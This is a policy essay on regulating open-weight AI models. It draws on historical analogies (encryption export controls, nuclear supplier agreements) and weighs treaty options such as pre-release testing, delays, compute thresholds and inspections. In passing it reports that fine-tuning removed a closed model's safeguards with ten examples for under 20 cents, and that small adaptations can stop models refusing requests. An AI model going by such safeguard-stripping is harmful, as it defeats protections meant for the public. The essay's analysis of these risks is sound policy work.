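If the leaders only slowed to half speed while the followers kept their usual pace, the lead would shrink as shown in the second row. If the leaders paused completely with a lead of 93 days, Raschka's latest estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the followers would catch up in about three months.

The last row shows what might happen if followers depended heavily on distillation. A follower gains less from training on a better model's answers as it approaches that model's level, and a paused leader offers no new model to learn from. Nobody knows how much followers depend on distillation. K3.1 Pro scored higher than GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that Moonshot can do more than imitate, but this is weak evidence because K3.1 Pro could also have learned from other closed models.

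The leaders could slow distillation further by continuing to train without releasing the results, but then a follower could not tell whether they had paused. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see each other's progress only after a delay. In the middle range of risk, if the possible disaster rate is never too high, pacing survives only when the delay is short, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a larger lead before its rival responds.

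A pause would also use up the head start of defenders who have access to closed models. If followers kept advancing at their usual speed, then after seven months the defenders would have no better models than attackers. The attackers would be no more capable than without the pause, but the defenders would have missed seven months of better tools.

Some followers might stop publishing their weights as they caught up, as Alibaba did with Qwen 3 Max, but Moonshot has kept publishing while leading the open developers. The leaders couldn't count on followers to stop publishing, so they would have more reason to pause if the main open developers had agreed to stop at the same level.

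### How openness could make agreement easier

Supporters of open weights can argue that closed development makes restraint difficult. If one company or country could keep a great advance to itself, its rivals would have a strong reason to race for it. Winning would be worth less if open developers matched each advance within months and gave it away. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the related point that agreements between states are more stable when the first to break them gains a smaller advantage in the race.

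Fudenberg and Koh's formulas show how much this could matter, although the paper doesn't apply them to open models. Suppose the disaster rate is a constant 0.9 whenever capability is ahead of safety research, and g, α and β are the same as in the earlier example. The thresholds are then 0.5 and 1, so racing is stable. If free competing models reduced α, the reward for a firm's own progress, from 2 to 1.5, the thresholds would fall to 0.25 and 0.75. Constant racing would no longer be stable, but pacing would be.

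This is a serious argument for openness when the competition is for profit. It is less convincing for governments that fear a rival will gain a decisive military advantage, since a copy six months later may come too late. It also depends on followers catching up quickly, which spreads dangerous capabilities as well as profits.

Open release might also build trust by letting rivals inspect each other's models. A government can test downloaded weights for as long as it likes without asking the developer, whereas Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited what the British and American institutes could do with K3 before its release. But a rival learns nothing from published weights about stronger models that the developer keeps for itself, which matter most if the rival is worried about cheating. A developer could also let inspectors test a model without releasing it to the public.

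In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the United States and China would find it easier to agree on safety standards if both had frontier open models, because their commitments would be comparable. If the United States proposed limits that affected only Chinese models, China could see them as a pretext for weakening its industry. Hedlin therefore wants the American government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers that produce safe and capable open models.

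The concern about one-sided limits is well founded, since a state that publishes no frontier models gives up very little by agreeing not to publish them. But spending tens of billions on open models would create more companies with a reason to resist limits, and might increase what the United States gains from releasing models. The United States could instead offer to restrict something it already has, such as its closed frontier models.

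Hedlin also suggests that the United States could develop better safeguards and share them with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. New American open models would then spread the safeguards to the rest of the world. But developers can share a method for removing dangerous knowledge from training data without publishing a frontier model, so the suggestion mainly supports openness about safety research. Publishing the model would help outsiders check whether the method worked, though a weaker model might be enough for that.

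The remaining argument is that if only a few companies and two governments control the best models, everyone else has to trust them not to abuse their power or cut off access. The June 2026 order gave people a concrete reason to fear this. A limit on open weights could therefore make the countries it excludes more determined to develop their own models or support a developer that ignores the limit. A weakest-link agreement can't hold if many such countries are able to train dangerous models.

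### Does restriction undermine safety?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) extends this concern, arguing that restricting access to open models without offering a supervised alternative may move risks elsewhere instead of reducing them. This is because users would turn to unofficial channels, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules, where there is less oversight.

Gomes's evidence shows that people evade restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees in their organisations were using prohibited public AI tools. But neither case involved a ban on publishing weights, and the evidence doesn't show how much activity the restrictions prevented.

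Evasion makes a restriction counterproductive only if it adds more harm than the restriction prevents. Suppose a restriction stops 60 of 100 equally harmful uses and pushes the other 40 into hidden channels. Total harm rises only if each of those 40 becomes more than 2.5 times as harmful (100 ÷ 40). That could happen if monitoring had been catching most of the serious cases. But nobody monitors people who run downloaded weights on their own machines, so little oversight is lost if they switch from an American open model to a Chinese one. More is lost if a customer leaves a hosting company that watches for misuse.

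Gomes also argues that restricting open weights does not address the underlying weakness that fine-tuning can remove safeguards. Researchers also removed them from a closed OpenAI model through its fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. This is a fair criticism of developers that sell fine-tuning without adequate checks, but a closed developer keeps controls over its service that the publisher of an open model gives up. Gomes accepts that the features that make open weights useful to poorer countries cannot be separated from the risks.

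The argument is strongest for those poorer countries. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had regions with specialised AI chips. The United States and China together had 49 regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. Governments that already resent depending on other countries for computing power would have little reason to help enforce a limit on open weights.

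The paper's warning applies mainly to restrictions that one country imposes alone or that offer users nothing in return. If the main suppliers all held back, users would have fewer alternatives. Gomes expects that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more activity visible to auditors, although some people would still evade them. Countries that can't train their own models would also have a reason to support the limit, since they would lose the subsidy if the limit collapsed.

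## What happened when earlier controls met technology that was published or shared?

Governments have tried before to control technology that others had reasons to share. American export controls on encryption covered software that anyone could copy, and nuclear suppliers sold reactors abroad while trying to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. A 2025 US rule covered AI model weights.

### The US rule on AI diffusion

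In the Biden administration's last week in office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a rule on exports of AI chips and model weights. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if the model had taken at least 10²⁶ operations to train. It also covered weights trained in other countries on chips made with American technology. Officials would normally refuse the licence, but companies based in the United States or 18 close partners didn't need one for most destinations if they met security standards. Foreign customers could still use any model through an app or programming interface.

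The Bureau set the threshold at 10²⁶ because controlling the weights of smaller models would have been ineffective. Those weights were already stored around the world, and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts also expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

Developers had to count the operations used in fine-tuning as well as in the original training. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer also had to count the operations used to generate that data and, if the other model was closed, the operations used to train it. A small model distilled from a very large one might therefore need a licence only if the larger model was closed.

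Published weights needed no licence. The Bureau knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged that, "for now", the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. It mentioned benefits to small research groups working on safety, defenders against cyberattacks, and small companies that had built some of the best translation software on open models.

The rule also exempted some closed models, because the Bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if they could download a better one. The exemption covered any model trained with fewer operations than would be needed to match the most capable published model using the best published methods. The law firm ArentFox Schiff described this in *The Parting Blow* as letting the threshold "float upwards".

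Suppose that matching the best open model would take 6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is below 10²⁶, so control begins at 10²⁶. If a company in any country then publishes a model that would take 4 × 10²⁶ operations to match, the threshold for control rises to 4 × 10²⁶.

| Closed model | Training operations | Before the open release | After the open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Licence required | No licence |
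| B | 3 × 10²⁶ | Licence required | No licence |
| C | 6 × 10²⁶ | Licence required | Licence required |

If researchers later published a method that halved the number of operations needed to match the open model, the threshold would stay at 4 × 10²⁶, because the rule didn't allow it to fall as methods improved. The release would also increase how much further people could train a published model without a licence. The limit was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher, so in the example it would rise from 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶.

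The exemption was only roughly related to danger, because it depended on the number of operations rather than on what a model could do. If model B's developer had better methods than anyone had published, B could be more capable than the open model and still be exempt.

The US government had also seen political advantages in open release. In *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 report, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA) expected American open models to win foreign users, strengthen alliances and help the United States set global norms. It also warned that rival states could use American weights to get around chip controls. NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models developed elsewhere. That soon changed, beginning with DeepSeek's release of R1 five days after the rule was published.

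The rule was never enforced. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that Nvidia and similar companies opposed it from the start. In May 2025, before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The rule was still legally in force a year later, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department formally removed the control on weights only on 19 November 2026. The same measure tightened control of computing power by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale.

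We therefore can't tell from this case whether licensing weights would have worked. The main opposition to the rule concerned chips, so open models did not defeat it. But officials who were worried about weapons and cyberattacks saw little point in controlling a model weaker than one anybody could download. China's draft controls of October 2026 similarly exempt technology that is already public.

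American policy still treats open models more leniently than closed ones. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the White House's voluntary review scheme for frontier models, completed in summer 2026, apparently leaves out open models. In June 2026, the government used export-control powers against Anthropic's closed models after their release. The law firm Paul, Weiss cautioned that acting after release won't always work, particularly with open models.

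### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys an eavesdropper has to try. Until 1996 the US government classed most encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a State Department licence to export it. From 1992 they could fairly easily export programs with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possibilities. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 computers. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possibilities.

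Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) for free in 1991. A Senate bill had called for the government to have access to encrypted messages, and he wanted people to have the software before any such law passed. Other people put PGP on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years but never charged him. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, because the export rules didn't restrict books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of a newer version to recreate the software legally.

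Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student, sued the government in 1995 after it told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal court ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. An appeals panel upheld the decision in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and a judge eventually dismissed the case without settling the question for the whole country. In 2000 a different appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, also held that the First Amendment protects source code. Open-weight developers could argue that the same protection covers weights, but people can understand far less from reading a model's billions of weights than from reading source code.

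The new rules, issued in January 2000, let companies export mass-market encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a one-time review. People who published source code for free only had to tell the government where they had put it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 text still lists encryption with symmetric keys longer than 56 bits as controlled, although mass-market products can be exempt from the strictest controls.

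The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control forum set up in 1996, had already excluded software "in the public domain" from its controls, meaning software available without restrictions on sharing it further. Copyright alone doesn't disqualify software. China isn't a member, and the arrangement doesn't legally bind the countries that are. The United States, for example, at first still required export licences for public encryption code. Model weights under a permissive licence seem to fit the same exclusion. Weights under licences with strict commercial conditions, like Kimi K3's, are a harder case.

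### Why the encryption controls ended

PGP's publication doesn't explain why the controls ended when they did, because they lasted almost nine more years. They also still affected what most people used. Web browsers sold abroad usually had weak encryption, although PGP was free. PGP was also hard to use. Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, gave twelve people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt an email with it, and only four succeeded. Public code helped determined people far more than it helped everyone else. Many more people can use a published AI model, because hosting companies run it for them and they can give it instructions in plain language.

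Industry opposition explains the timing better. By the late 1990s, American companies wanted to sell secure browsers and online shopping abroad, and a majority of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the controls. Foreign competition strengthened the companies' case. In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. Some of those products used published algorithms, so openness did matter, but mainly because it meant the controls cost American companies sales without keeping encryption from foreigners. Bernstein's lawsuit also put pressure on the government, which risked losing in a higher court.

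Officials had feared that strong encryption would leave the police and intelligence agencies unable to read intercepted messages. In 2000 American courts reported 22 wiretaps in which investigators encountered encryption, and it didn't stop them from reading the messages in any of these cases. These figures came too late to explain the change in policy, though they may help explain why the government didn't reverse it. They also don't cover intelligence agencies, which don't publish what they fail to read, or the later period when encryption became standard on phones and police complained about it much more.

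The controls also caused harm. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported the weak keys designed for 1990s exports, and that attackers could make modern browsers use them. This is a reason to worry about limits that deprive defenders of good tools.

Encryption software, like model weights, is easy to copy and impossible to recall. But encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, while a model with a dangerous capability can help its user attack thousands of other people. The mild consequences of lifting encryption controls are therefore weak evidence that releasing such a model would be safe. The political history is more relevant, because Nvidia, the cloud companies and businesses that build on open models could become as powerful a lobby as the software companies were.

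### Nuclear reactors for influence and sales

The United States kept its nuclear technology secret after the Second World War, even from Britain, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain tested one in 1952. In his Atoms for Peace speech in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology instead. The United States then supplied research reactors and fuel to dozens of countries, which promised to use them peacefully. It hoped to gain influence, open markets for American companies and compete with Soviet offers. At a 1955 conference in Geneva, governments also published much of the chemistry for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium, a bomb material, from used reactor fuel.

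Canada gave India a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India built its own reprocessing plant, extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel and used it in a nuclear explosion in May 1974. India called the test peaceful and said it had kept its promise of peaceful use.

Meanwhile, other suppliers were offering even more sensitive technology. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight power reactors, along with reprocessing and uranium enrichment plants, both of which can also produce bomb material. German manufacturers needed export orders, and Brazil wanted to make its own fuel after the United States became a less reliable supplier. Brazil completed only one of the reactors, in 2000, and the German enrichment method never became commercially useful. But the Brazilian navy secretly developed a different method, and Brazil gave up its weapons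 ambitions only around 1990.

France signed a contract in 1974 to build a reprocessing plant in Pakistan. American officials pressed France to cancel it, and France stopped in 1978, after handing over most of the designs. This probably delayed Pakistan's plutonium programme, but Pakistan turned to uranium enrichment, using designs that the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had stolen while working in the Netherlands. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

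India's test and these sales led seven suppliers, including France, which hadn't signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Soviet Union, to begin meeting in London in 1975. The group became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had grown to fifteen countries when it published its guidelines in 1978. Members agreed to require international inspections for listed exports and to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. This reduced suppliers' fear of losing orders to less cautious competitors. Developers who stopped publishing weights would face the same problem.

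Sales of complete reprocessing and enrichment plants became much rarer, but outsiders could still undermine the Nuclear Suppliers Group. China, which didn't join until 2004, helped Pakistan's nuclear program, and A. Q. Khan's network later sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Members also sometimes put influence ahead of the rules. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from its main condition for nuclear trade, partly to build a closer relationship with India.

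### Why states supplied nuclear technology, and whether it spread bombs

In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig studied why states give other countries the most sensitive nuclear help, such as bomb designs, weapons-grade material, and enrichment or reprocessing plants. He found that states were more likely to give this help when they couldn't project military power over the recipient, when they and the recipient shared an enemy, and when they were less vulnerable to pressure from a superpower. A state that can send its forces almost anywhere loses more when another country gets the bomb. Kroenig found little evidence that commercial motives explained the help. He also found that countries that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

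Matthew Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance* (2012) covers ordinary civil nuclear cooperation, using more than 2,000 agreements from 1950 to 2000. He too found that suppliers mostly had strategic reasons for helping, such as strengthening alliances and countering shared enemies, though some also wanted secure oil supplies. Countries that received more civil help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced a military threat. The help gave them trained people and equipment, which made a bomb seem more achievable.

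The disagreement is over whether ordinary reactors spread weapons. In a 2010 exchange with Fuhrmann, Kroenig argued that sensitive assistance mattered, not civil cooperation in general. Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that civil programmes increase technical capacity but argues that they also make secret weapons work easier to detect and sanctions more costly. It is also hard to show that reactors cause proliferation, because a government that already wants a bomb has more reason to ask for a reactor. The evidence that shared technology spreads weapons is strongest for enrichment and reprocessing.

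Kroenig's and Fuhrmann's findings apply only partly to open weights. A nuclear supplier could help its friends and refuse its enemies, but a developer that publishes weights helps both. Open release is therefore a poor way to strengthen an ally against a common enemy, which may be one reason commercial motives seem to matter more for AI models than they did for sensitive nuclear technology.

### The Article IV bargain

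Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections of their civil facilities. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, as long as they keep that promise. It also commits all parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Article VI separately commits every party to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

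The treaty doesn't specify whether Article IV covers enrichment and reprocessing. Iran has long claimed that it does, while the United States has often opposed enrichment in countries that don't already have it. Restricting the riskiest technology made the treaty safer but its bargain less attractive, and many developing countries complained that the Nuclear Suppliers Group was a cartel that withheld what the treaty had promised them.

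### Materials and copies

Reactors differ from weights mainly because they need materials and continuing supplies. After the 1974 test, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, which then struggled for years to build reactors and produce enough heavy water on its own. The United States restricted fuel for India's Tarapur power station, though France took over the supply in 1982. Cutting off India didn't undo the test, but it slowed the rest of the nuclear programme and showed other countries that breaking a promise could have serious consequences.

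Inspectors can also count nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and India's Canadian reactor could make around ten kilograms in a good year. By contrast, Kimi K3's weights are a 1.56-terabyte file that a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download in about three and a half hours. Each new copy costs almost nothing and leaves the original unchanged. A supplier can still refuse to sell chips, but that doesn't stop anyone who already has suitable hardware from running the model.

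## What could an international agreement on open weights require, and could it be checked?

An agreement on open weights could require as little as a shared test before each release, or as much as a limit on training. Each of the terms below would have affected Kimi K3 differently. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later.

### Tests before release

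The mildest term would require developers to let independent testers examine a model before its weights are published, but developers would still decide whether to release it. Under this term, K3 would probably have come out on the same day, since British and American institutes tested it before release. But the institutes would have had a right to fuller access, and could have tested the model's knowledge of biology as well as its hacking ability.

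Common tests would also make developers' safety judgements comparable. Özcan and colleagues note that Anthropic warned in 2025 that its closed Opus 4 model might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An updated version of DeepSeek's open R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks that July. Those benchmarks don't measure knowledge of weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but without a shared test it was hard to tell. Özcan and colleagues want government safety institutes to set risk thresholds. They also recommend "safety cases", structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model meets a stated standard.

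Testing the weights alone could miss much of the danger. Hanna Foerster told Hall that a lot of it comes from the harness, the software that lets a model run code and act on its own. Testers would have to try K3 with several good harnesses and fine-tune it as an attacker might, and somebody could still build a better harness after the release.

Some Chinese experts seem open to shared testing. Graylin and colleagues report that several people at the July conference in Shanghai volunteered support for an international evaluation standard modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Participants also discussed mutual recognition, in which each country accepts the other's test results. Under such an arrangement, Moonshot could have had K3 tested in China without handing an unreleased model to American officials.

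The testers would need new legal powers. Paul Triolo considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China, but it also develops its own models, and he found little public evidence that it can demand a competitor's model before release. The American review scheme is voluntary and apparently leaves out open models. Gilad Abiri (2026) argues in the Chinese news outlet Caixin that the Chinese and American governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

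### A delay for defenders

A stronger agreement would add a fixed wait between announcement and publication, during which vetted defenders could use the model. Eleven days is very little time for defenders to start using it. At the rate Commey assumes for illustration, a defender would have a 7% chance of putting the model to use within eleven days, 46% within 90 days and 71% within six months.

A 90-day wait would have moved the release of K3's weights to 14 October, nine days before Moonshot announced the model's successor, K3.1 Pro. Moonshot could have sold access to K3 in the meantime, but it was so short of computing power that it had stopped taking new subscribers. To use other companies' machines, it would have had to license the weights to them privately. A wait of this length is a much heavier burden on a developer that replaces its flagship after three months than on one whose models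 last for years.

### A ban above a threshold

The clearest proposal for a ban is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI). They suggest that states agree not to allow the release of weights for models above certain capability thresholds, such as the skill of an expert virologist.

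They argue that great powers can deter one another but can't reliably deter terrorists. They also think no AI company could keep its weights safe from a determined superpower without crippling itself. So they think publicly releasing weights that could help people make weapons of mass destruction could be a far greater threat than a rival state stealing them. The ban would not require either superpower to slow down, which makes it easier to accept than most limits on AI.

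It is unclear whether the ban would have stopped K3, because the British and American assessment covered only hacking. The proposal also doesn't say who would decide whether a model had reached the level of an expert virologist. A developer that wanted to publish would have a reason to test its model badly, and a rival government to exaggerate the danger.

A compute threshold would leave less room for argument. Moonshot reported training Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. If it used as many for K3, which activates 104 billion parameters per token, training K3 took about 6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹ × 1.55 × 10¹³ ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. More tokens or heavy post-training would raise the total, so 10²⁵ is a reasonable low estimate.

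| Threshold | Where it appears | Did K3 cross it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Proposed treaty banning larger training runs | Yes, about tenfold |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk | Probably |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | The 2025 US rule on closed weights, and one test in China's draft | Probably not |

Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course between banning open weights and publishing them freely. Most models would stay open. Developers would share risky but scientifically useful models only with approved researchers, as the UK Biobank does with medical data, or let people use them in a closed computing environment without copying the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier. Under this system, university laboratories might have received K3, but companies such as DigitalOcean could not simply have downloaded it and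 sold access.

Weights shared only with approved researchers can still leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online about a week later. If 200 institutions each had a 1% chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak would be 87%. Closed computing environments avoid most of this risk, but researchers can't change the model as freely in them.

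### Where the EU's exemption stops

The European Union already has binding rules that treat open models differently by risk. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model normally has four basic duties:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to companies that build on the model;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

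Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties, but not from those on copyright and training data. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use.

The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, although the developer can contest this. The European Commission can also designate models trained with less compute. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not it publishes the weights.

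K3 probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption even if it fell below the threshold. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses, and K3's licence requires one from large hosts. So if Moonshot offers K3 in Europe, it probably has to meet the four basic duties, and also the duties for systemic risk if the compute estimate is right.

None of this prohibits publication. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but an order to recall K3 would not affect copies that others had already downloaded. According to Özcan and colleagues, the voluntary code of practice that helps companies follow the Act steers open developers towards safeguards and documentation before release, because they can't easily monitor the model afterwards.

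### Duties on hosts

Governments could also regulate the companies that distribute and run models. They might require Hugging Face and similar sites to refuse to host banned weights, and require cloud companies to identify large customers and cut off those who use models for attacks.

Duties on the companies that host K3 could still have reduced the harm from it after its release. More than ten companies sell access to the model, and few criminals can afford a suitable server. Moonshot could help enforce these duties, because large hosts already need its permission. Moonshot could add monitoring requirements to the contracts in which it asks for a share of revenue.

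Download sites are harder to control. They can check an upload's digital fingerprint against a list of banned files, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. People can also share models without these sites. Mistral released its first model in 2023 by posting a link to a file-sharing network, where users download pieces of a file from one another. Banning K3 from the main sites would make it harder to find, but people could still get it elsewhere.

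### Limits on training

The strongest requirement would stop developers from making the model at all. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute believes that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require inspectors to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance. A council, initially the United States and China, would oversee the treaty, and either country could veto its decisions.

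Moonshot could not legally have trained K3 under this treaty. The draft has no article on publishing weights, so a developer could apparently publish any model it had been allowed to train. The draft does forbid publishing banned research, such as methods that would make training much cheaper. In a separate list of immediate steps, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States work with China on standards for open weights and for tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

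Nobody could stop people from using weights already in circulation, so the proposed treaty would instead limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. If the estimates for Cursor's Composer 2 are right, Cursor used about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it from Kimi K2.5, which is 170 times that limit. Adaptations below the limit would remain legal, including many that stop a model from refusing requests.

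Such a treaty would also block many useful models, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for it. They chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Their argument for limiting training early is especially strong for open weights. If running a model is enough to cause a catastrophe, governments have to control its use as well as its training, and they can't control its use once anyone can download it.

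### What inspectors could see

If Moonshot had uploaded K3's weights in violation of a treaty, everyone would have known within hours, but no penalty could have removed the copies people had already downloaded.

It may also be hard to tell who is responsible. A developer could give its weights to somebody who posts them anonymously, then claim they were stolen. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a strong model under the name Miqu. Mistral's chief executive later said it was a watermarked copy of an older Mistral model, leaked by a customer's employee. A watermark can show whose copy leaked, but not whether the leak was deliberate, and further training might erase it.

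An agreement could set security standards in advance and punish developers that hadn't met them. This would be fairer than holding developers responsible for every leak, which would give them a strong reason to protect their weights but would also let a hostile state put a rival in breach by stealing its model and publishing it. Inspectors would need to see a developer's defences before a leak, because the developer could alter its records afterwards.

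Compute thresholds weaken over time because training keeps getting more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Their proposed treaty would leave groups of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Years of progress | FLOP needed to match a model that takes 10²⁴ today | Time on 16 H100 chips |
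|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

A single discovery can also bring much of this progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at the usual rate. Their proposed treaty would therefore restrict research as well as computing. Inspectors would interview researchers and follow their careers, which many scientists would find intolerable. A publication ban based on capability tests would not need research controls to keep its threshold meaningful, but testers would have to update the tests.

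### Three places to check

Tests before release come closest to measuring what matters. Anyone can then easily check that the published model is the one tested by comparing the fingerprints of the two sets of weights, although testers can only examine models they know about.

Large computing clusters are much harder to hide than files. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s or more from their size and power use. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 chips, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Inspectors could use sales records, cameras and visits to check the rest. They could also limit the speed of connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a model does. If a site looked suspicious, its government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a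 joint American and Chinese request.

Inspecting clusters isn't enough to enforce a ban on publication, because uploading a model takes almost no computing power. But inspectors can tell testers which models exist, which makes inspection and testing much stronger together than either is alone. For example, if inspectors knew that Moonshot had completed a training run the size of K3's, they could ask why it hadn't submitted the resulting model for testing.

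Finally, an agreement could require checks on those who host the models. Scher and colleagues would also monitor any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory. K3's weights take up 1,560 gigabytes, so any group that held the whole model in fast memory would be monitored. But compressing the weights to three bits each would shrink them to about 1,050 gigabytes, which is below the threshold, probably at some cost in quality. DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would need only about 800 gigabytes at four bits each. Checks on hosts can therefore catch efficient use of the very largest models, but attackers could use a slightly smaller one.

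These checks would also intrude on legitimate users. A hospital that downloads a model to keep its records private won't want a foreign inspector to see how it uses the model. Inspectors would usually have to limit themselves to checking the number and type of chips, and look at customers' activity only when they had evidence of an attack.

### Control without an agreement

The United States can restrict American chips without China's consent. Its licensing rule of 19 November 2026 covers data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale, including data centres outside China. Chinese developers had been using these foreign sites to get access to chips they couldn't import. Triolo reports an allegation that Moonshot used Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia.

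The rule could delay the models that follow K3. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. A delay would give defenders more time, whether or not the rule was meant to do so.

But the rule treats a developer that tests its models carefully the same as one that publishes without testing. It may give Moonshot more reason to publish, as earlier chip controls seem to have done. Chinese developers told Graylin that a shortage of computing power also leaves them with less to use for safety tests. They have an interest in saying so, though the claim is plausible.

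The rule would be more useful for safety coordination if the United States offered something in exchange. For example, it could grant chip licences to developers that submit their models for testing and wait before publishing, and withdraw the licences if a developer broke its promise. American officials would have to accept that the chips could help Chinese developers catch up. They would also have to persuade China that the United States wouldn't withdraw the licences for unrelated reasons.

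### Leaving the agreement

States are more likely to join an agreement if they can leave it, but an easy exit weakens everyone's confidence in it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers this problem for an agreement between China and the members of NATO to limit training compute, and recommends a five-year term. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

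A member could leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so the members would still have time to respond. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 agreements. The START nuclear treaty required six months and the Washington Naval Treaty two years.

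Scher and colleagues would require a state to give twelve months' notice before leaving the agreement, and to surrender its large groups of AI chips or disable them under supervision. This would make leaving much less dangerous, but it would also make governments more reluctant to join.

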